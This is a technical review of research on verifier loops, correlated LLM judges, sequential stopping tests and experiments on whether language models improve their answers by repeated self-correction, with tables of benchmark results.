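Extra checks can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. In another of Han's examples, right answers also vary in how easily they pass, and they pass each check 67% of the time on average. The share that is right peaks at 78.7% when an answer must pass five checks and falls to 62.3% when it must pass twenty. By then, the checks are removing right answers faster than the remaining wrong ones, many of which almost always pass.

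False rejects can lower the ceiling pd/s even in a loop that keeps generating new answers, because the ceiling depends on d, the chance that a right answer passes. If each extra check lowers d proportionally more than f, the ceiling drops however many answers the loop generates. Han suggests that false rejects only add time in such a loop, but that does not follow.

Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but studies of real judges have found that they often make the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking a majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The loop's final accuracy on these problems changed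 by at most 0.3 points, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same method raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of attempts.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 5.1% of items. If the judges had made mistakes independently, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test. The study estimates that the panel supplied as much information as 2.18 independent judges.

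Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer were more likely to agree when both were wrong, which suggests that mixing developers should help. But it also found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Han recommends also changing the kind of evidence, for example by running a program or consulting an outside source.

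A developer can test the independence assumption by running the verifier twice on a sample of the generator's own wrong answers. If 30% pass each check and the checks are independent, 9% should pass both. In Han's example, 15.3% pass both, which gives a correlation of 0.3. Two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate the correlation, but not the ceiling. The ceiling depends on how many wrong answers pass every time, and even with five verdicts per answer, a developer cannot reliably distinguish an answer that always passes from one that passes 97% of the time.

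### Wald's sequential test

A consecutive-pass rule treats one failure as decisive, even after several passes. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a test that weighs passes and failures together after each observation to determine whether to continue. It compares two hypotheses, for instance that a draft is right and that it is wrong. The test divides each observation's probability if the draft is right by its probability if the draft is wrong, then adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total.

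With the approval rates from the VRR-Stop example, 80% for right drafts and 30% for wrong ones, an approval adds log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, to the total, and a rejection adds log(0.2/0.7), or −1.25. The test accepts the draft when the total reaches log((1 − β)/α) and rejects it when the total falls to log(β/(1 − α)), where α is the permitted chance of accepting a wrong draft and β is the permitted chance of rejecting a right one. At 5% each, the boundaries are 2.94 and −2.94. The test therefore accepts a draft after four approvals in a row and rejects it after three rejections in a row, but needs more votes when the record is mixed.

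The upper boundary is the logarithm of 19. A right draft is at least 19 times as likely as a wrong one to produce any given record that reaches this boundary, so a wrong draft reaches it at most about 5% of the time. Because clear cases end early, the test needs fewer observations on average than a fixed-length test with the same error rates.

Like any false-accept rate, the 5% is the chance that the test accepts a given wrong draft. If only 2% of drafts are right and the test errs 5% of the time in each direction, 72% of the drafts it accepts are wrong. The calculation assumes the votes on a draft are independent.

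*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) assumes an upper bound, q, on the chance that a false claim passes each check, instead of assuming that the checks are independent. A person checks a model's claim in stages. Each passed check multiplies an evidence value by 1/q, and one failed check rejects the claim. If q is 0.3 and the person accepts the claim once the value reaches 100, four passes are enough, and a false claim is accepted at most 1% of the time, however the model adapts its answers.

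The bound has to hold at every stage, given what has happened so far. In Han's first example, a wrong answer that has already passed three checks has a 69% chance of passing the fourth, so a q of 0.3 would be far too low. The 1% limit also covers only one review. A model that can submit a new false claim after each rejection has up to a 10% chance of getting one accepted in ten reviews.

### The test applied to debate

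Morandi's rule applies Wald's test to a judge's scores for the debaters' agreement. It describes the scores with two beta distributions, flexible curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With the curves in the worked example, Beta(6, 3) for debates that have converged and Beta(3.5, 6) for those that have not, a score s adds

−0.577 + 2.5 log s − 3 log(1 − s)

| Score | Amount added | Decision after one round |
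|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4.71 | Stop, converged |
| 0.78 | 3.34 | Stop, converged |
| 0.60 | 0.89 | Continue |
| 0.52 | About 0 | Continue |
| 0.20 | −3.93 | Stop, not converged |

The paper gives 3.50 for a score of 0.78. This doesn't match its formula, but the decision is the same. A debate that scores 0.60 and then 0.70 stops after the second round, because the second score adds 2.14 and takes the total just past the 2.94 boundary. If the total stays between the boundaries, the debate is capped at eight rounds. The program always returns the debaters' majority answer, with a label showing how the debate ended.

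Debate fits Wald's assumptions poorly. His test assumes that what it is testing stays fixed, whereas debate is supposed to change the debaters' positions. Scores of 0.30 and then 0.45 suggest that the debaters are moving closer together, but they add −2.52 and −0.78 to the test's running total, so the test stops the debate and concludes that it failed to converge. Successive scores are also correlated because each round builds on the last. In Morandi's simulations, a correlation of 0.6 between successive scores raised the error rates from below 2% to about 7%. Those simulations still treated each debate as either converged or not converged from start to finish.

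Morandi then tested the rule on real debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 also acting as judge. The debates used 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
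| GSM8K | Five fixed rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | One vote, no debate | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU | Five fixed rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the sequential test used about a quarter as many calls as five fixed rounds. None of the accuracy differences within either set of questions was statistically significant. But a single vote without debate used even fewer calls, so most of the calls the test saved were for unnecessary rounds.

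### Agreement and truth

For the real debates, Morandi changed the two curves to represent scores from debates that ended on the right answer and scores from debates that ended on a wrong one. The test could then measure evidence of correctness, as long as the judge's agreement score differed between the two groups.

On GSM8K, the judge gave right answers a mean score of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.38. However, Morandi fitted the curves to only 40 questions, and at the accuracy these models reached, 40 questions would include about one wrong answer. When a test question asked how many children are in a park with six girls and twice as many boys, all three models answered 18 and the judge gave a score of 1.00, which added 266.7 to the total. Taken literally, that one score multiplied the odds that the answer was right by about 10¹¹⁶. No sample of 40 questions can justify such a number, which comes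 from the shape of the fitted curves at the extreme end of the scale. The 5% error limit means little when it is based on numbers like these.

On MMLU, the mean agreement score was 0.93 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones, so it barely helped to tell them apart. On 99.5% of questions, the total stayed between the boundaries until the debate reached the eight-round cap.

A better judge of agreement would not remove this problem entirely. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defines a "shared-error floor", the probability that all the models settle on the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect those cases, because they look exactly like unanimous right answers.

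Morandi interprets the MMLU result as the test correctly not stopping because the signal was uninformative. The test still failed to limit the number of calls, using more than twice as many as five fixed rounds for the same accuracy. The two groups' scores were already nearly identical on the calibration questions, so a developer could have rejected the rule for MMLU before running it.

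## Experiments on extra rounds of self-correction

### Where the early gains came from

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the gains reported in early self-correction experiments depended on oracle stopping, in which the experimenters used the answer key to decide which answers to revise. One method had improved accuracy by about 7% on GSM8K and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

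Huang and colleagues ran the same procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, then answered again with the feedback in its prompt, for at most two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K questions and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, and GPT-4 on a random 200 from each to reduce the cost. They also tested both models on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine several facts.

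| Model and questions | First answer | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | With oracle stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

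Without the answer key, neither model rose above its starting score. On GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers to 183 and then 178 without the key, but reached 195 with it. Reitich notes that because the key kept GPT-4 from changing right answers, the gain must consist of exactly four corrected answers.

These numbers are small. If GPT-4's first-round drop came only from correct answers turning wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation, but if some wrong answers were also corrected, the drop could easily be noise. The fall in scores for nearly every model and test is stronger evidence.

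Oracle stopping inflates accuracy especially on multiple-choice questions. CommonSenseQA has five options, so after a wrong first answer, two different random guesses from the remaining four would include the right one half the time. Such guesses would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, most of the way to the 89.7% it reached with oracle stopping. They would raise GPT-4's from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reached.

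Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same test fell by half after one round of self-correction. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer can push it towards one of them.

The wording of the review prompt affected how much accuracy fell. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts on two more models. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo started at 91.5% and scored 90% or 91% after two rounds with each prompt. Llama 2 started at 62.0%. After one round, it scored 43.5% with a prompt that asked for any serious problems and 58.0% with a prompt that asked it to verify the answer and explain. After a second round, its score with the verification prompt had fallen to 41.5%. None of the prompts improved accuracy on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA.

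### How right answers become wrong

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how self-correction changes individual answers. The benchmark has 1,340 questions from college textbooks on materials science, such as how strong a steel must be to work as a spring. Five models that do not reason at length before answering took the 1,025 questions that have no images. Each model answered, looked for problems in its answer and revised it once.

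The revisions made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Four of the models lost between 1.2 and 4.2 points, and Llama 4 Maverick gained 0.3. About 67% of the first answers were right, so the models changed roughly 10% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 14% of their wrong ones. At that accuracy, to break even they would have had to correct wrong answers at about twice the rate they spoiled right ones.

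In 69.6% of the harmful flips, the model identified a nonexistent fault in a correct solution and revised the solution to remove it. About 238 correct answers became wrong this way, more than the total number repaired. Most of the other harmful flips came from changes to rounding, new calculation errors, confused facts and invented requirements.

The reviews also missed real errors. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, 56.1% were unchanged and 28.1% became a different wrong answer. When a revision succeeded, the review had usually identified a specific error, such as a wrong formula, an arithmetic mistake or a misread question.

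Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. This fits the break-even condition, since the models got more of the easy questions right at first.

Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a solution in this field takes nearly as much knowledge and care as producing it. As an alternative to review, they had the models write Python code and base their answers on its output. This raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points for four of the five models and barely changed it for GPT-4.1.

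### Detecting an error and fixing it

A model that revises badly may fail to notice its errors, or it may notice them and fail to repair them. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured the two abilities separately. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on three tasks:

- MalAlgoQA, with 709 mathematics questions that have four options each
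- TISER, with 250 questions about the order and timing of events
- 908 film reviews, for which the model had to predict the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10

On the second pass, each model saw the question again with its earlier answer, which it could keep or change. For comparison, the researchers had each model answer again without seeing its first attempt. If revising does no better than starting fresh, seeing the first answer has not helped. The researchers ran both versions ten times.

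On MalAlgoQA, revision and a fresh start gave statistically indistinguishable results for four of the five models. Claude 3.5 did two points worse when it revised. On TISER, four models again showed no significant difference, but Claude 3.5 did 1.8 points better when it revised. The paper's text reports no significant gain anywhere, although its table of tests marks this gain as significant. On the film reviews, all five models did worse when they revised, with mean squared error 8% to 29% higher than for a fresh start.

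The models could often detect their errors on MalAlgoQA, where they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On the film reviews, they changed wrong ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones, so they were poor at detecting which ratings needed changing.

Tao and colleagues measured only the models' ability to fix errors by telling them whether each MalAlgoQA answer was right, without revealing the correct option. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix a third of its errors on average.

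| Model | Wrong answers repaired after the model learned they were wrong |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |
| Random guess among the other options | 33.3% |

Only two of the five models clearly beat guessing, and two did much worse. Tao and colleagues suggest that telling a model only that its answer is wrong often fails to make it abandon a confident mistake. The weaker models gained mainly because they rarely changed correct answers, and all five kept at least 97% of the answers known to be correct.

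*KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) reported a much more favourable result, also using a similar signal. It gave 16 models puzzles and reasoning problems based on newly invented rules. Self-correction improved every model, by 10.36% on average, and most of the improvement came in the first two of four rounds. But each round began with a message that the answer was incorrect, and the reported correction rates count only problems still unresolved from the round before, which implies that the answer key decided which problems got another round. KOR-Bench therefore measured oracle stopping, which rules out harmful flips from correct to incorrect answers. The highest correction rate, 44% in the first round, came in a multiple-choice category, where the message also eliminates an option.

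Models repair errors much more reliably when the feedback contains the missing fact. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a loop that checks a model's claims and supplies a reference value when it finds a mistake. The model repaired 80% to 97% of the flagged errors, but the share of errors flagged ranged from 19% to 94%. At a 90% repair rate, the loop would remove 17% of all errors at the low end of that range and 85% at the high end. If the loop flags an error without supplying the value, the model has to find the value itself, which it can almost never do for an obscure fact it never learned.

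Tao and colleagues also continued the MalAlgoQA experiment for up to five passes with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In one version a model kept revising its own answer. In others it worked from two of its own independent answers, or from an answer by the other model. Almost all the change came in the first revision. A second model helped only when the weaker model saw the stronger one's answer, and that gain did not last beyond the first step.

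Repeated revision can also make the check that ends the loop less reliable. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers after each iteration, and an answer left the loop once the model judged it correct. The models became worse at recognising right answers over the iterations, so right answers stayed in the loop and later revisions made them wrong. Without an added safeguard based on confidence, the loop broke more answers than it fixed. Selection may explain part of the decline in recognition, because the right answers that are easiest to recognise leave the loop first.

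### When an answer is easier to check than to find

Tao and colleagues explain their results with an argument from information theory. A model produces its first answer from the question, so the answer contains no information about the truth that the question lacked. Showing the model its first answer again therefore cannot reduce uncertainty about the right one.

The argument would be conclusive for a reasoner with unlimited time, but a real model has limited time, and some answers are much easier to check than to find. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks with this in mind, including SAT, which asks for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a long list of conditions, such as "A or not B". Finding such values can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the list.

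Five models each revised their answers once, without outside feedback. SAT accuracy rose for all of them, and revision removed about 66% of the errors on average. The same models answered text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The table gives rates calculated from the paper's counts of changed answers.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT: right answers spoiled | SAT: wrong answers repaired | HLE accuracy | HLE: right answers spoiled | HLE: wrong answers repaired |
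|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 6% | 50% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 74% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 0.5% | 68% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 0.7% | 58% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 0% | 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% | 16% |

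The Gemini Pro row combines two versions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE.

On SAT, the models seem to have checked their answers rather than solved the problems again. Mistral solved only about a third of the problems at first, so a fresh attempt at each one would probably have replaced many of its correct answers with wrong ones, whereas revision replaced 6% of them.

The HLE gains may not reflect better reasoning. DeepSeek changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained 6.5 points, because it had so few right answers to lose. A random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, and four of the models initially scored below that, so changing answers more or less at random could have raised their scores. Only two of the five HLE gains were statistically significant.

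Stav and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single benchmark. BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, includes some with answers that a model can check and others, such as recommending films, that have no clear check. Two AI judges scored each task on how checkable its answers were and how much reasoning it required. Tasks with more checkable answers gained more from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65), as did tasks that required more reasoning (0.54). The judges' scores are uncertain, and Stav and colleagues treat this part as indicative.

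Across the seven sets of tasks, which included three word games, scores improved significantly in 19 of the 35 combinations of model and task and fell in four. One of the four was Claude Haiku 4.5 in Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to a group of target words. The model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a high revision rate can be a sign that the prompt needs changing.

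This is the best evidence that intrinsic self-correction can work. It also limits how widely the conclusion of Huang and colleagues applies, because their tests had few answers that a model could check so mechanically.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models often check and correct their work before they answer, so a further review may help them less. Gemini Pro's small gains on HLE fit this explanation, although in general a model with high scores also has less room to improve.

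Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested repeated self-correction on GSM8K, the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, did not change for o4-mini, and fell for GPT-5 and four other models. Liu and Meng give the number of models as seven, but these results cover eight.

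The models that avoided a loss had harmful-flip rates below 0.5%. At 95% accuracy, a model that changes 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones breaks even if it corrects 9.5% of its wrong answers, while one that changes 2% has to correct 38%. The break-even condition depends on starting accuracy, so it does not imply one cut-off for every model and task. The 0.5% boundary also comes from very few models, and a somewhat different number might have separated those that lost accuracy from those that didn't equally well.

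Changing the prompt tests the idea better, because the model stays the same. When Liu and Meng had GPT-4o-mini verify its answer first, its harmful-flip rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. If the 2% is a rate per round, the original loss must have built up over at least four rounds, since the model could lose at most two points in each.

The prompt prevented damage but produced almost no improvement. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt can suppress harmful flips, but real gains require a model that is better at repairing its errors, which probably requires further training. They also tested adaptive self-consistency, which stopped the harmful revisions, but asking the model to state its confidence lowered the result by 3.8 points.

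Tao and colleagues repeated their MalAlgoQA test on two newer models. One revision took extra computation and slightly lowered both models' scores. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

Recent models also have trouble choosing among their own answers, which matters when a loop has to decide which draft to return. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested two of them on 86 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, with eight attempts per problem. GPT-5.4-mini found the right answer at least once on 54.7% of the problems but picked a right answer on only 41.9%. It achieved 36% of the improvement possible from extra attempts, and Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026.

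### Revising programs

Programs can be checked more reliably than most written answers because the loop can run them. But in many coding loops a model also writes the tests or the critique, and mistakes in either can lead to revisions that break working code.

*ExeCRE* (2026) compares three methods of this kind. On many problems, two earlier ones, TextGrad and ConTested, triggered corrections to code that was already right. Some of these corrections left the code working but still took time and money. TextGrad improved a little in the first iterations and soon levelled off. ConTested's accuracy stayed below that of the unrevised programs and hardly changed between iterations.

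ExeCRE's own method creates tests from reference programs, estimates each reference's reliability, and discards tests from those that score below 0.95. It sent far fewer correct programs back for revision and showed no drop in the early rounds. More rounds did not make up for the misleading feedback in ConTested, so test quality matters more than the iteration limit in a loop like this.

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested repeated repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four sets of programming tasks, in Python and Java. Some loops gave the model only the latest critique, and others gave it its full revision history. Whether a failed program was eventually fixed depended overwhelmingly on the task, so later rounds go mostly to tasks the model is unlikely to solve.

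### How the set-up shapes the result

Revision can appear to improve an answer when the feedback prompt contains task instructions that the first prompt lacked. Self-Refine reported a large improvement on constrained generation, the task of fitting a long list of concepts into a sentence, but much of that gain came from the added instructions. When Huang and colleagues ran the task with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 and took seven calls to the model. They then moved the fuller instructions from the feedback stage into the first prompt. A single call scored 81.8, and revising those drafts lowered the score to 75.1.

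Some of the accuracy lost in revision can come from the prompt, as it did in Tao and colleagues' film-review test. Their original prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's work and asked the model to agree or disagree, which may have encouraged the model to disagree. When they repeated the test with a neutral prompt that asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, the models revised much less often and lost less accuracy, but they still did worse than before revision.

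Revising an answer also takes more computation than answering once. Stav and colleagues compare each revised answer with the first one, so their results do not show whether a second independent attempt, or one longer attempt, would have done as well with the same amount of computation. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie et al. (2025) benchmarked self-correction methods alongside plain chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps once. They found that self-correction could improve reasoning, but chain-of-thought prompting was competitive in both accuracy and efficiency.

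Most of these experiments also test only a few rounds. MatSciBench and the study by Stav and colleagues use one revision, and Huang and colleagues use two. Tao and colleagues use up to five passes, but only on one multiple-choice benchmark. These experiments provide fairly good evidence about the first revision, but little evidence about loops that run for dozens of rounds.

Nearly all the answers are also short enough to mark as right or wrong. A revision to a long report or a large program can fix one part and damage another, and a single mark would hide both changes. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no consensus on when self-correction works. The later experiments give a clearer answer for short, checkable problems, but Stav and colleagues explicitly exclude long-form writing, summarisation and code synthesis from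 theirs.

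## Experiments on signals that a single model's revisions are finished

Most of the experiments above fixed the number of rounds in advance. Without an outside check, a loop can instead stop on one of three signals: the text has stopped changing, the model is confident in its answer, or the model reports that it has finished.

### When the wording settles

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* tested the first signal on scientific prose. GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, ten times each. The researchers instructed it to make the writing clearer and more concise, keep every claim and number intact, and leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal. After each revision, they calculated the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the previous version into the new one, divided by the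 length of the longer version.

Their stopping rule is short:

1. Revise the text.
2. Calculate the edit distance from the previous version and the change in word count.
3. Stop if the distance is below 0.02 and the word count has changed by less than 3%, two revisions in a row. Otherwise, revise again.

All 50 abstracts met this condition. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. At the default temperature, the run of small changes began at step 2.42 on average, and at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, it began at step 1.38. A loop using this condition to stop would have to wait for both small changes, so it would run for roughly three or four revisions instead of ten.

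At the default temperature, the average edit distance followed the curve

Δ_t ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where t is 0 for the first revision. The curve gives edits of about 6.5%, 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% for the first four revisions. Each revision removes about 60% of the remaining distance above a floor of 0.7%, where the changes are small matters such as punctuation and hyphens. The model was still changing 44% of the abstracts at the tenth revision, so a rule that waits for an identical text can run much longer than one that tolerates small edits. Even an identical text may not last. At temperature 0, every abstract came back unchanged at least once, yet four of the 50 changed again at the tenth revision.

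Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, the first revision and the tenth revision for ten of the abstracts, and preferred the tenth every time. The average clarity scores it gave them were 4.0, 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5, respectively. It did not rate the version at which the rule would have stopped, so it is unknown whether stopping there lowers quality. The revising model had to preserve every claim, so the experiment tests the rule only on changes to wording, not on correcting errors in answers.

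### When the meaning settles

Shrivastava tested a convergence test on questions that have right answers. The questions came from HotpotQA, each with about four passages of text. One copy of a small Llama model wrote an answer and another criticised it, for up to six rounds. The full rule adds a test of quality to the convergence test from the cypress example, and applies four conditions in order:

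1. Stop if the critic approves the draft.
2. Stop if the distance in meaning has been below 0.06 for two consecutive revisions.
3. After a warm-up, stop if the quality score is no higher than the previous draft's.
4. Stop at six rounds.

The quality score is a weighted average of four marks from a judge, one of which measures whether the passages support the answer. Shrivastava ran all six rounds once for each of 60 test questions, then applied every rule to the same drafts. Always running six rounds scored 0.670, the baseline in the table.

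| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in meaning only | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval only | 6.00 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Full rule | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Three fixed rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Best draft, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved more than a third of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but always stopping after three rounds saved over half. Four-fifths of all revisions had a distance below the 0.06 threshold, and the rule cannot stop the loop before the third draft, so it behaved much like a fixed limit of four rounds. Stopping at the first draft used the fewest tokens and scored highest of the practical rules, although its lead could be chance. HotpotQA answers are short, and a model with the right passages often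 needs only one attempt.

The full rule stopped earlier than the distance rule but still used more than twice as many tokens as six fixed rounds, because the judge had to read every draft. The quality test did not improve the final answers, even though the judge had the reference answer, which it would not have in practice. The critic never ended a loop early, so it did not help either.

Choosing the best draft in hindsight scored 0.115 higher than running all six rounds, which Shrivastava takes as evidence that finding the best draft is the harder problem. Some of that gap is probably noise, because the judge's scores vary and the highest of six noisy scores will usually beat the last one even if all six drafts are equally good.

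### Why a settled answer can be wrong

A model leaves the errors it overlooks unchanged, just as it does correct statements, so stability can be weak evidence that an answer is right. In the earlier example, each round makes 5% of right answers wrong and corrects 20% of wrong ones. If wrong answers otherwise stay the same, about 90% of the right answers and 64% of the wrong ones are unchanged after two rounds. For a model that starts at 60% accuracy, an answer that is unchanged after two rounds is only 68% likely to be right. If the model corrected only 5% of its wrong answers per round, two unchanged rounds would provide no evidence that an answer is right.

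In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) looked for this kind of stagnation in 144 ten-step sequences covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the model received only its previous output and an instruction to improve it without adding new information. In the other half, DeVilling added a single outside check at the third step, such as doing a calculation or verifying a fact.

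Without the check, the average edit distance fell from 0.193 in the first two steps to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or declined slightly, so the text was settling with its errors still in it. With the check, the edit distance rose 28%, from 0.148 at the second step to 0.190 at the fourth. This rise does not show that accuracy improved, because new information would make a model rewrite more whether or not the text became more accurate.

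The experiment used three small models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It left out larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Opus, as DeVilling acknowledges in a summary, *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*.

The results also show how much a convergence test depends on its threshold. DeVilling counted a sequence as settled once its average edit distance over three steps fell below 0.05. Only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences settled, typically at the fifth step, and only 4 did with a threshold of 0.02, so most of these loops would have run to their limit with either threshold. GPT-5.5 brought every abstract below 0.02 within a few revisions. A threshold that suits one model and task may therefore rarely stop the loop for another.

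### When the model is confident

A loop can use a model's confidence to stop before any revision. Zhang built a gate that examines a model's first answer and determines whether to revise it. The study covers 29 open-weight models on three tasks, which are GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and judging whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations (Corr2Cause).

The gate uses several signals from the first answer: the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, the margin between "yes" and "no" or between candidate numbers, whether the answer has the required format, and whether it matches the option the model scored highest. A classifier learns from labeled examples which answers a revision is likely to fix and which it is likely to spoil. This differs from detecting wrong answers, because revising a doubtful answer may leave it just as wrong.

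To set the threshold, the program divides the training examples into parts and makes predictions for each part with a classifier trained on the other parts. It picks the threshold that works best on those predictions and keeps it fixed for the test questions. It does not compare a round's expected gain with the resources the round uses, whereas the optimal threshold of Hammar and colleagues is based on that comparison.

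The gate has to beat two simpler policies, never revising and always revising. The figures below count model-task combinations, and the gate produced a result for most of them.

| Task | Always revising lowered accuracy | Gate beat both simpler policies | Gate's median gain over the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20 of 28 | 19 of 25 | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 10 of 28 | 5 of 28 | 0.1 points |
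| Corr2Cause | 9 of 26 | 5 of 25 | 0.3 points |

The gate helped most where revision was risky. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% with the gate. Where revision worked well, the gate added little or prevented the improvement. Always revising raised Llama 3.1 8B from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, and the gate raised it only slightly further, to 43.6%. Always revising also raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, but with the gate its accuracy stayed at 56.1%.

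Confidence alone was a weaker guide. With a simple threshold on the confidence signals, the gate beat both policies in 10 of 17 runs on BoolQ, 4 of 14 on GSM8K and 1 of 15 on Corr2Cause. The runs covered different models, so these counts are not strictly comparable with those for the full gate.

The GSM8K scores need particular caution because Qwen2.5-72B started at 40.9%, while the far smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 74% in the VRR-Stop experiments. Something in the set-up, perhaps length limits or the way it extracts answers, probably kept many answers from being counted as correct. A revision that fixes an answer's format would then count as a recovery. Zhang also could not match every result to a saved configuration and a separate set of test questions, and describes the gate results as exploratory.

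### Leaving a chain of thought early

A reasoning model runs a similar loop within a single response, in its chain of thought. Early-exit methods cut this chain short when the answer seems ready. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) made models answer from unfinished chains and found that the answer often stopped changing early, with a large part of the reasoning still to come.

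Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, compared ten early-exit methods on five reasoning models. They recorded one full chain for each question and applied every method to the same chain. One of the ten, DEER, relies on confidence:

1. Let the model reason until it reaches a transition in its reasoning.
2. Have it write the beginning of an answer.
3. If its confidence in that answer is high enough, end the reasoning and write the final answer. Otherwise, discard the trial and continue.

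The table gives DEER's accuracy on two of the models. The last column shows a form of oracle stopping, which ends reasoning at the smallest budget that produced a right answer.

| Model and task | No reasoning | DEER | Full reasoning | Best budget in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics and science | 38.1% | 77.3% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
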